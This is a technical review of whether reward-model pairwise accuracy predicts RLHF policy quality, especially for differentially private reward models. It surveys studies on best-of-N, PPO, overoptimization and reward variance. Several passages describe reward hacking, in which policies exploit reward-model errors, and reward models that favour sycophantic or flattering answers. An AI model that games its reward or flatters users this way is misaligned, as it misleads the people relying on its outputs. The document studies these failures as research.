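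The PPO correlation of 0.61 is uncertain. Wen and colleagues obtained it in their main experiment, with the KL penalty set to zero. When they later compared several penalties, the correlation was 0.48 at zero, 0.67 at 0.05 and 0.63 at 0.10. They suggest that a moderate penalty may make the outcome more predictable, but the two results at zero differ by almost as much as the results at different penalties. The 90 combinations also involve only ten reward models, so they are far from 90 independent observations.

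Even a good correlation doesn't guarantee that the most accurate reward model will produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues ranked the policies and averaged 1/rank for the policy from the most accurate reward model. The average would be 1 if this policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO.

They also tried measuring accuracy with five responses per prompt instead of two, which gives ten pairs per prompt. The correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, but these gains are smaller than the variation between test sets in the two-response version. When the total number of responses was fixed, adding responses per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. When the number of human comparisons was fixed instead, more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N but had no significant benefit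 for PPO.

When the test data are private and the total number of responses is fixed, using more responses per prompt means adding more noise to a published score. With 8,000 responses, a developer can test 4,000 prompts with two responses each or 1,600 prompts with five. In the second case, one prompt and its responses can change the accuracy by 2.5 times as much, so the score needs 2.5 times as much noise to protect them.

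The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted policy performance. Best-of-N results were easiest to predict from accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response, while PPO results were easiest to predict from accuracy on pairs of a top and a middling response. PPO pushes the policy further, so it depends more on how the reward model orders good responses. Rewriting the test prompts also weakened the correlation between accuracy and PPO results. A private reward model could therefore do well on pairs from an old dataset but still poorly rank the better responses that a policy learns to write.

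Calibration, the match between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy, was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This matters for randomized response because training on flipped labels without a correction shrinks the margins. Shrinking all rewards by the same factor doesn't change which response best-of-N selects. In PPO with a KL penalty, shrinking weakens the reward relative to the penalty, but a developer can compensate by lowering β.

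These results are only partly transferable to private reward models:

- The standard was sometimes a noisier reward model than the one under test. With a private model, the developer wants to know how well noisy training approximates a clean standard. When the model trained on unflipped labels was the standard, its rewards hardly fell as best-of-N selected from more responses. When a model with 15% flipped labels was the standard, they fell noticeably for nearly all the others. The pooled correlations mix both situations.
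- The flips overlapped. Training sets with 10% and 15% flipped labels differed on only 5% of the labels. With independent random flips, they would differ on 22%, so separately randomized reward models would probably resemble each other less.
- Wen and colleagues trained entire language models with a regularized version of the usual loss, not with the corrected loss that Chowdhury and colleagues derived for flipped labels.

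Wen and colleagues also trained reward models on different amounts of data, from one tenth of the set to all of it, without changing the labels. This experiment is relevant because randomized response acts much like a loss of data. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well among these models than among reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suspect that the models were too similar to each other. Private reward models at neighbouring values of ε may also be too similar.

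### Policies that people compared

Frick and colleagues ran the most realistic test, in which people judged the final policies. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored every response. For each prompt and reward model, they made a preference pair with the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a randomly selected response as the rejected one. They then trained nine copies of the Llama model with DPO, one on each reward model's pairs, and put them on Chatbot Arena. Over six days, users cast 12,190 votes on these policies and three unmodified models.

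| Reward model | Accuracy on human pairs | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| No preference training added | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
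| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 points, so the scores below 1178 are not clearly worse than the starting model's. But the four reward models behind those scores brought no visible improvement.

OffsetBias and Nemotron had almost the same accuracy, 59.1% and 59.3%, but their policies' final scores were 28 points apart, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a 28-point lead means winning about 54% of contests. So a reward model with about 59% accuracy could lead to a real improvement over the starting model or to none.

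Accuracy was still the best predictor of the final Arena scores among the measures that Frick and colleagues computed on the human pairs. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole language models, instead of individual responses, had almost no correlation with those scores.

The accuracies and Arena scores in the table have a correlation of 0.71, but this depends heavily on the two Athene models, which some of the same researchers had developed. Among the other seven models, the correlation is 0.28. The evidence that higher accuracy gives a better policy is stronger for a difference between 60% and 65% than for differences among reward models near 60%.

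A reward model's weakest category was more informative than its average. Frick and colleagues split the human pairs into categories such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts. The correlation with the Arena scores rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to each reward model's lowest results. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, which is a reason to look at a private reward model's accuracy by category.

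The experiment used DPO on responses written in advance, so the policy couldn't generate new responses during training and learn which ones the reward model overrated, as it can with PPO. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, concluded that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They studied long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many points during its training, which gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these saved models to train three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, with PPO. For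 all three aspects, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

This doesn't establish that high accuracy does harm. Suppose accuracy makes no difference above some level, and a developer compares policies from 20 reward models above it. Each model is equally likely to produce the best policy, so the most accurate one does so only one time in 20. The best policy will therefore usually come from a model in the middle of the range, even if extra accuracy is harmless. The plateau that Malik and colleagues found would produce the same pattern.

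The judges were also reward models, with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%. They were barely better than the best reward models under test, so their errors may have affected which policy ranked first. The study measured accuracy on yes-or-no classifications rather than on rankings of response pairs. Chen and colleagues note that they used one dataset, one reward-model architecture and only T5 policies. They attribute the result to overfitting but leave to future work how well the reward models generalize to new kinds of data.

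The less accurate reward models in the study had stopped training at a different point, which changes a model in other ways than flipped labels or noisy gradients do. The study is therefore no reason to add noise in private training in the hope of a better policy.

### How low is too low?

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, found a case where a reward model with no better than chance accuracy was useless, as one would expect. They studied whether an AI assistant that can read someone's emails and calendar reveals too much when it writes a message. They did not use differential privacy. They collected human judgements on 1,350 pairs of assistant responses and used part of this data to train reward models that compare two responses directly.

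Before this training, three small language models matched people's verdicts on 43%, 48% and 52% of 200 held-out pairs. A tie was a possible verdict, so picking one of the two responses at random would score at most about 50%. Tamber and colleagues found that rewards from such an untrained model made the policy worse than it was at the start. After training, the three reward models reached 77%, 77% and 83%, and all three policies improved. The share of responses that neither revealed sensitive information nor left out something important rose from 19% to 26%, from 13% to 18% and from 19% to 26%.

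Policies trained with these accurate reward models left out important information more often than before, in 59% to 62% of responses compared with 41% to 53%. The reward models had been trained to predict leaks and overall preferences, but not on the labels for omissions. The policies avoided leaks partly by withholding too much, even though the reward models agreed well with human preferences on existing pairs.

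The experiment included no reward model with an accuracy between 52% and 77%, so it can't show at what point rewards become useful. Even if the figures were directly comparable, a private reward model with 59% accuracy would fall in this gap.

A reward model with near-chance accuracy can also help a policy if the test pairs measure something other than what the policy needs. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good responses to the same question, only one of which fits a particular user's wishes. They tried six reward models on a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with best-of-16 and with PPO. A larger language model scored the results from 0 to 1 on how well they met each user's wishes.

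| Reward model | Average accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The starting policy averaged 0.136. The least accurate reward model came second in both uses. On arts and entertainment questions its accuracy was 48.5%, yet it gave the largest best-of-16 improvement of the six in that area. A likely explanation is that both responses in each test pair were good in general, while the tiny policy's responses varied widely in quality. A reward model that scores clear, relevant responses higher can improve such a policy even if it doesn't capture the individual user's preferences.

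The Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor, mainly because it did better than two older benchmarks and ranked the best reward model first. But with only six reward models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 or more about one time in four. They point out that each accuracy was measured on hundreds of pairs, which makes the accuracies precise, but the correlations are still calculated from only six models. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90.

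### What carries over to private reward models

The correlations from these studies look less contradictory next to their designs:

| Study | Reward models | Best-of-N | Policy training | Judge of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-N, 17 for PPO | 0.87 | plateau with PPO | public tests |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 0.75 | 0.61 with PPO | another reward model |
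| Frick and colleagues | 9 | – | 0.71 with DPO | people |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | 0.26 | 0.37 with PPO | a language model |

The case for using accuracy to predict best-of-N results is fairly strong. The two larger comparisons support it, and the exception used six reward models and tested them on pairs that differ from the policy's own responses. Best-of-N also resembles the accuracy test, since in both the reward model ranks existing responses.

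In reinforcement learning, accuracy is more useful for identifying bad reward models than for choosing among reasonable ones. Malik and colleagues call it a prerequisite for good training but not a sufficient condition. There is ample support for the claim that accuracy is not sufficient, and two reasons are overoptimization and reward variance, meaning how widely the rewards spread over a policy's likely responses. However, accuracy is a prerequisite only if the test pairs resemble what the policy has to learn, as the success of InternLM2-1.8B demonstrates.

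For best-of-N sampling with a private reward model, a clear rise in accuracy, say from 60% to 65%, is a good sign that the policy will improve. In reinforcement learning, the same rise may not improve the policy. The 0.76 points of accuracy that Cho and Sun gained from a looser privacy budget are too few to predict a better policy in either use.

None of these six studies trained a reward model with DP-SGD. Cho and Sun did, but they never report accuracy and policy quality for the same reward model, and Gao and Yang report win rates without the matching accuracies.

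Flipped labels are an imperfect substitute for DP-SGD. Each flip affects one training pair, and many flips partly cancel out, whereas the noise in DP-SGD goes directly into the parameters. Two reward models trained with the same ε could be equally accurate but give higher rewards to different kinds of response, so a study of how accuracy affects the policy would need several training runs at each privacy budget to see how much the policies differ.

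Best-of-N would let such a study run with little compute for reward models like Cho and Sun's. The reference policy could generate one pool of responses, the frozen Gemma model would process each response only once, and every private head could then score the whole pool with little further computation. Most of the work would be judging the selected responses, and a response selected by several heads would need to be judged only once.

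## Why can equally accurate reward models produce different policies?

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two responses gets the higher reward. A policy trained with a reward model also depends on how far apart the rewards are, which responses the model overrates, and how it scores responses unlike those in the test set. Two reward models can therefore have the same accuracy and lead to very different policies. Nearly all the evidence comes from non-private reward models, so applying it to private ones is mostly inference.

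### The size of the margins

The ideal policy under a KL penalty weights each response by e^(η · reward), where η = 1/β. If two responses start out equally likely, the one with the higher reward gets a share σ(η · margin) of their combined probability. At η = 1, that share is 52% for a margin of 0.1 and 95% for a margin of 3, but the accuracy test counts both pairs as correct.

This can decide whether a policy improves at all. Suppose there are ten prompts, each with one better and one worse response, and the reference policy gives either with probability 50%. Two invented reward models each order six of the ten pairs correctly:

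| Reward model | Margin on the six correct pairs | Margin on the four wrong pairs | Better response after reinforcement learning, η = 1 | Better response with best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −0.1 | 76% | 55% |
| B | 0.1 | −3 | 33% | 55% |

Reward models A and B both have an accuracy of 60%, but A improves the policy and B makes it worse than the reference policy. Best-of-2 gives the same result with either model because it uses only the order of the rewards. For the same reason, multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the result of best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, a developer can correct a uniform error in scale by adjusting η, but not an error that differs from pair to pair.

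The size of the rewards also limits how far the policy can move. Cho and Sun show that if every reward lies between −B and B, the ideal policy can change the probability of any response by at most a factor of e^(2ηB). With B = 1 and η = 1, that is a factor of 7.4.

Training on flipped labels without a correction shrinks large margins more than small ones, so adjusting η can't restore them all. At ε = 1, raising η to 2.3 would make a true margin of 1 act like 1 again, but a true margin of 4 would act like 2.2, and the better response would get 90% of the probability instead of 98%. Wu and colleagues avoid this distortion by including the known flipping probability in the model and choosing the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. With enough data, the estimated margins are then roughly the right size.

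Imprecise rewards do more damage when η is large. Cho and Sun say this is why their private reward model did badly in the synthetic experiment with 100 pairs and η = 2. DP-SGD noise probably harms a policy most when it makes the reward model prefer the wrong response by a large margin, but this error lowers pairwise accuracy no more than a near-tie that the noise has narrowly reversed.

### Reward variance

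A reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a policy poorly if it gives nearly the same reward to all the responses the policy is likely to generate. Razin and colleagues use reward variance to measure this spread, defined as the variance of the rewards over the responses a given policy generates for a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. If a policy generates only two responses, each half the time, a reward gap of 0.1 between them gives a variance of 0.0025, and a gap of 1 gives 0.25.

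Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows reinforcement learning. The time it takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the one used in training. Policy training works by comparing the rewards of likely responses, and if these hardly differ, the gradient is close to zero. The proof shows that higher derivatives are small too, which keeps the gradient from recovering quickly.

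A further theorem compares two extreme reward models. One is perfectly accurate but assigns almost equal rewards to all likely responses, so training with it can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. The other ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives one good response a far higher reward than the rest. Training with it soon makes that response common, provided the policy initially had a reasonable chance of producing it. Because reward variance depends on which responses the policy tends to produce, the same reward model can also improve one policy quickly and another slowly. The proofs of these results assume exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible response.

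To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues let an existing reward model, ArmoRM, stand in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs, some with responses from the starting policy (Pythia-2.8B) and some with responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They built another by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order. The table lists three of the five, the squeezed version and the true reward, all put on the same scale:

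| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True rewards squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

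Training with the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training with an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

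Those negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues had designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. High variance also helps mainly in short training runs. With longer training on an imperfect reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

High variance is also of little use if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not increase correspondingly.

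Private reward models may run into the same problem. Noise in the weights of a linear head adds a random component to every reward, which tends to increase the variance but carries no information about quality. A policy could then learn quickly but in the wrong direction. Uncorrected label flips tend to reduce the variance instead. To the extent that they shrink all margins by the same factor, rescaling the rewards to a standard scale would solve this. Cho and Sun report accuracy but not reward variance, so it is unclear how well their reward model would train a policy in reinforcement learning.

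### Selection favours overrated responses

Small margins and low variance don't affect best-of-N, but overrated responses do. A response can get the highest reward in a pool because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and larger pools contain more overrated responses.

Wen and colleagues analyse this with a simple model in which the reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Let ρ be the correlation between the reward and the true reward across responses to a prompt. Wen and colleagues write the accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but there is an exact formula:

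accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

The true reward of the selected response is ρm standard deviations above the average, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For N = 16, m is 1.77.

| Accuracy against the true reward | ρ | Gain in true reward, best-of-16 | Share of the apparent gain that is real | Wins against a random response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.28 | 0.49 | 8% | 64% |
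| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 35% | 78% |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 | 100% | 94% |

The fourth column is ρ², Wen and colleagues' measure of overoptimization. At 59% accuracy, the selected response gets a high score from the reward model, but 92% of its apparent advantage is noise and only the remaining 8% is real improvement. In this statistical model, selecting from more responses always helps, but slowly. Best-of-1000 at 59% accuracy gains 0.90 standard deviations, less than best-of-16 at 70%.

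These accuracies are measured against the true reward, whereas Cho and Sun's 59% measures agreement with human labels, some of which are wrong. If 75% of the labels match the majority view and the errors are independent, 59% accuracy on the labels corresponds to 68% on the majority view and a best-of-16 gain of 0.95. These estimates are probably too high, because people and reward models both make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

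The model also gives a rough estimate of how much privacy noise reduces a reward model's accuracy and best-of-n gain. Suppose a reward model is 70% accurate and privacy noise increases the variance of its rewards by a quarter. If the noise is independent across responses, accuracy falls to 68% and the best-of-16 gain falls from 1.04 to 0.93.

Errors that are not independent can produce a far worse policy at the same accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks the worst 29% of responses above all the others but otherwise gets the order right. It misorders only the pairs with one response from each group, so its accuracy is also 59%. Best-of-16 would select a response from the worst 29% more than 99% of the time, and the selected response would beat a random one in about 23% of comparisons, compared with 64% under independent noise.

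DP-SGD noise probably falls between these cases. It is random, so it has no tendency to favour bad responses, but the errors it causes are correlated across the pool. Selection therefore favours responses that are extreme in whatever direction the noise points.

Wen and colleagues' reward models did not always follow the Gaussian model. The true reward sometimes fell as N grew, which independent normal noise can't explain. They suspect the drop came from other forms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

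### How far can a developer push?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trace the standard picture of overoptimization to a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a fixed reward model in place of human judges. The true reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then levelled off or declined. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect.

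That rise and fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that overrating every response by the same amount does no harm in best-of-N, however large the error. It cites later theoretical work in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model overrates the responses that optimization favours.

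Aouad and colleagues add the missing law for the amount of data. In their theoretical model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation s. The gain over the reference policy is then at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-N, the usual value of K is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 at N = 16. The bound is then 1.92 standard deviations, close to the 1.77 that perfect rewards achieve. Once K passes the logarithm of the data, further optimization has nothing left to exploit except errors.

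To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The highest true reward across all N grew roughly with √(log M), and this curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. The relationship also held when they reweighted the responses by e^(η · reward), as an idealized form of reinforcement learning would, but for the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well.

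Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels for the two smaller reward models. The noise changed 33.6% of the labels, and the curve still explained about 95% of the variation. Randomized response changes the same share at an ε of about 0.7, but it flips clear-cut and close pairs equally often, whereas their noise mostly affected close pairs. Randomized response would therefore do more harm at the same flip rate. A good fit also describes only the shape of the curve, not how much the noise reduced true reward.

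If the law applies to private labels, privacy reduces the achievable reward less than it reduces the effective amount of data. With 32,000 pairs and randomized response, the smaller effective number of pairs lowers √(log M) by only 8% at ε = 1 and 15% at ε = 0.5. The true loss could be larger, because p further reduces the number of useful comparisons. Privacy would also move the peak to a smaller N or a smaller η, so settings tuned on a non-private reward model could push a private one too far. Finding the peak is also difficult. Aouad and colleagues located it using the true reward, which a developer doesn't have.

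*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training for legal reasoning with a hand-designed reward that scored surface features such as citations and legal jargon. This score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero from the start. A learned reward model would usually track the true reward better, but the example shows that a reward can rise without the policy improving.

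One remedy is to account for the uncertainty in each reward. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models gave widely different scores to the same response. Some of that disagreement may be a harmless constant offset. In an illustrative calculation, though, a policy that ignored the uncertainty had a 39% chance of ending up worse than the initial policy, compared with 0.15% for a policy that allowed for it. Private training may suit this approach because the amount of noise added to the gradients is usually public, but a developer would still have to estimate how that noise affects the final rewards.

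### Test pairs from another model

During policy training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses. The test pairs usually contain responses from other models, and a reward model may be much better at ranking those.

In Razin and colleagues' table, for example, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. The one trained only on the policy's responses ranked 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. A developer who tested on UltraFeedback would choose the first model, yet Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward.

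The prompts used to measure accuracy also matter. In experiments with four language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared accuracy on the prompts used for policy training with accuracy on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much worse at predicting which reward model would give the best policy, and it correlated negatively with policy performance. Variants of accuracy that account for how much each error harms training were better predictors than plain accuracy.

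Wen and colleagues got a less clear result. They replaced the benchmark's responses with responses from a single model and checked how well accuracy then predicted policy quality. With responses from the starting policy, the rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. Responses from three other models gave correlations of 0.68 to 0.70 for best-of-N and 0.53 to 0.60 for PPO. Using the policy's own responses therefore doesn't guarantee a better test, possibly because PPO soon moves the policy away from its starting point and even those responses become outdated.

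*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) demonstrates this drift in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions instead of text. The reward model was accurate on samples from the initial policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward rose and then declined. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples typical of the current policy brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

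Under differential privacy, each round of retraining would use more of the privacy budget, and giving some pairs heavier weights would increase their influence and so require more noise or more clipping. Keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable avoids both problems. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that reward accuracy during training was correlated with the size of the policy's gradient. They steer the policy towards regions where the gradient is small and report higher win rates, with GPT as the judge. Their method changes only the policy training, so it would count as post-processing if the prompts are public.

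Cho and Sun's theorem assumes that responses come from the reference policy, Gemma-2B-IT, but their 59% accuracy was measured on HH-RLHF, whose responses came from Anthropic's models. Accuracy on Gemma's responses may differ, and privacy noise could widen the difference. Less noise remains in directions where the training pairs vary a lot, and held-out pairs from the same dataset vary in similar directions. Gemma's responses may differ from each other along directions that vary little in HH-RLHF, where more noise remains. If so, the reward model would rank them less accurately than the held-out score suggests.

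### What pairwise error guarantees for best-of-N

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) analyze theoretically what best-of-N can achieve when the only known property of the reward model is its pairwise error. They draw two responses from the reference policy and record an error of 1 if the reward model reverses their true order, and 1/2 if either the true reward or the reward model, but not both, ties them. Without ties, the average error e is one minus the accuracy, measured against the true reward on the reference policy's responses.

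They assume that a true reward exists and that the N responses are independent, and they analyse one prompt at a time. They judge the outcome by win rate, the probability that the selected response beats a fresh one from the reference policy. Compared with any target policy, best-of-N loses at most a constant times

N · e · log(1/e) + excess(N / log(1/e))

in win rate. Here excess(M) is the part of the target policy's probability that lies above M times the reference policy's. It is zero if the target makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does.

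Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If N is too small, the sample may not contain the responses that the target policy favours. Raising N too far makes the reward model's errors matter more, because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely. Suppose a reward model ranks the worst 1% of responses above all the others and orders the rest perfectly. Its pairwise accuracy is 98%, but best-of-16 selects one of the bad responses 15% of the time, and best-of-100 selects one 63% of the time.

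Sriraman and Block also prove a matching lower bound. Any method that only samples from the reference policy and scores the samples will, in some cases, lose at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M · e + excess(M). Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues had earlier found it suboptimal, but they judged policies by their average true reward and reward models by squared error.

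This supports pairwise accuracy as a measure for best-of-N, since both depend only on the order of the rewards. However, the pairs must come from the reference policy and the labels must reflect the true order. Cho and Sun's test meets neither condition.

For reward models of ordinary quality, the guarantee is also too weak to be useful in practice. At 59% accuracy, e is 0.41. If the unknown constant is 1, the error term exceeds 1, the largest possible loss in win rate, once N reaches 3. The same is true at 70% accuracy. Keeping the error term below 0.5 for best-of-16 would require about 99.4% accuracy. The Gaussian model is more encouraging at 59% because it spreads the errors evenly, while the theorem must also cover the case where they are all at the top of the ranking.

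Win rate is also limited because it treats a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error gives no general guarantee about the average true reward. A reward model that overrates a rare but very harmful kind of response could still have a low pairwise error and a good win rate.

A small proposed change to best-of-N limits the damage from large pools. It picks a response at random from the top 1/M of the pool, ranked by reward, instead of returning the one with the highest reward. With 160 responses and M = 16, for example, it picks from the best 10. The error term then depends on M rather than the pool size N, so a developer can enlarge the pool without giving the reward model's errors more influence.

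## What does the score leave unsaid about alignment?

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model predicts the choices of the people who labelled its test pairs. A good score is only weak evidence that those choices reflect what people value or that a policy trained on them will behave well. It is no evidence that the training was private, which depends on a proof and on code that implements it correctly.

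### Biases that training and test labels share

When a developer splits a dataset at random, the training and test labels come from the same people and contain the same biases. Suppose 800 of 8,000 test pairs contrast a flattering answer with a more accurate one, and the labelers chose the flattering answer in 60% of them. A reward model that always ranks the flattering answer higher matches the labels on 480 of these pairs, and one that always ranks the accurate answer higher matches them on 320. If the two models do equally well on all other pairs, the one that rewards flattery scores two points higher overall, which is more than the 0.76 points Cho and Sun gained by raising ε from 0.5 to 2.

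Labels can also mislead a reward model when people have no such taste. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train many public reward models. When only one response in a pair was formatted as a list, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. They may have liked lists, or those responses may have been better in other ways.

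To separate these explanations, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite responses so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. The features were length, list format, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices but at +0.36 with a reward model's. The study's four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but reward models and people chose the overly agreeable responses about equally often.

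Testing on ordinary held-out pairs would not reveal that a reward model relies on lists or jargon. These pairs come from the same collection as the training pairs, so their chosen responses tend to have the same features, and relying on those features raises the score.

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of biased labels. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five public reward models gave correct answers higher rewards than incorrect ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. In another test, they took questions on which a reward model had ranked the right answer first and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The reward models then favoured the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The experiments don't establish whether these biases come from human labels or from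 the underlying language models.

Fein and colleagues then removed the part of each model's internal representation that tracked expressions of doubt. The reward models penalized doubt less heavily afterward, but their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed the improvement. The same technique failed when applied to agreement with the user, because it also made the reward models less likely to favour a user's correct answer.

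Removing a bias can lower the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two methods weakened the link between response length and reward but reduced overall preference accuracy. The methods also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Some of those prompts probably needed a long answer, so the models may have become worse at judging responses as well as less biased, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish the two.

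Replacing human labelers with an AI doesn't solve the problem either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between responses under instructions from the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its model Claude should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers had built the reward from named criteria, so they could see this and correct it by changing the weight. Cho and Sun's reward is also a weighted sum, but its 2,048 features have no names, so its weights are much harder to interpret.

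Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, so it does not remove a bias that many records share, such as a preference for long answers that may appear in thousands of them. User-level privacy would also limit the influence of a single prolific labeler, but not the influence of a bias that most labelers share.

### Forty dangerous pairs

Pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight, so preferring a wordy recipe to a concise one lowers the score as much as preferring a lethal dose of a drug to a safe one. If 40 of 8,000 test pairs involve serious danger, a reward model that gets all 40 wrong scores only half a percentage point lower than an otherwise identical model that gets them right. This difference is smaller than the score's standard error, so it would look like chance.

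Testing the 40 pairs separately would expose the bad model, but it would not establish that the good one is safe. If a reward model makes no mistakes on n independent pairs, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A reward model that ranks 40 dangerous pairs without a mistake could still have an error rate as high as about 7% on such pairs, at 95% confidence. To rule out an error rate above 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 dangerous pairs with no mistakes. Both figures assume that the test pairs resemble the dangerous situations that will arise in use.

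An average can also hide common failures. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) trained a version of Gemma 2 2B with DPO on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. They ranked the test responses by average log-probability per token. The model ordered 61% of the helpfulness pairs correctly but only 44% of the harmlessness pairs. Its average of 53% looks slightly better than guessing, even though it ranked the less harmless response higher in most of the harmlessness pairs. There were only 150 test pairs of each kind, so a model that was guessing might have scored 44% by chance, but the 17-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

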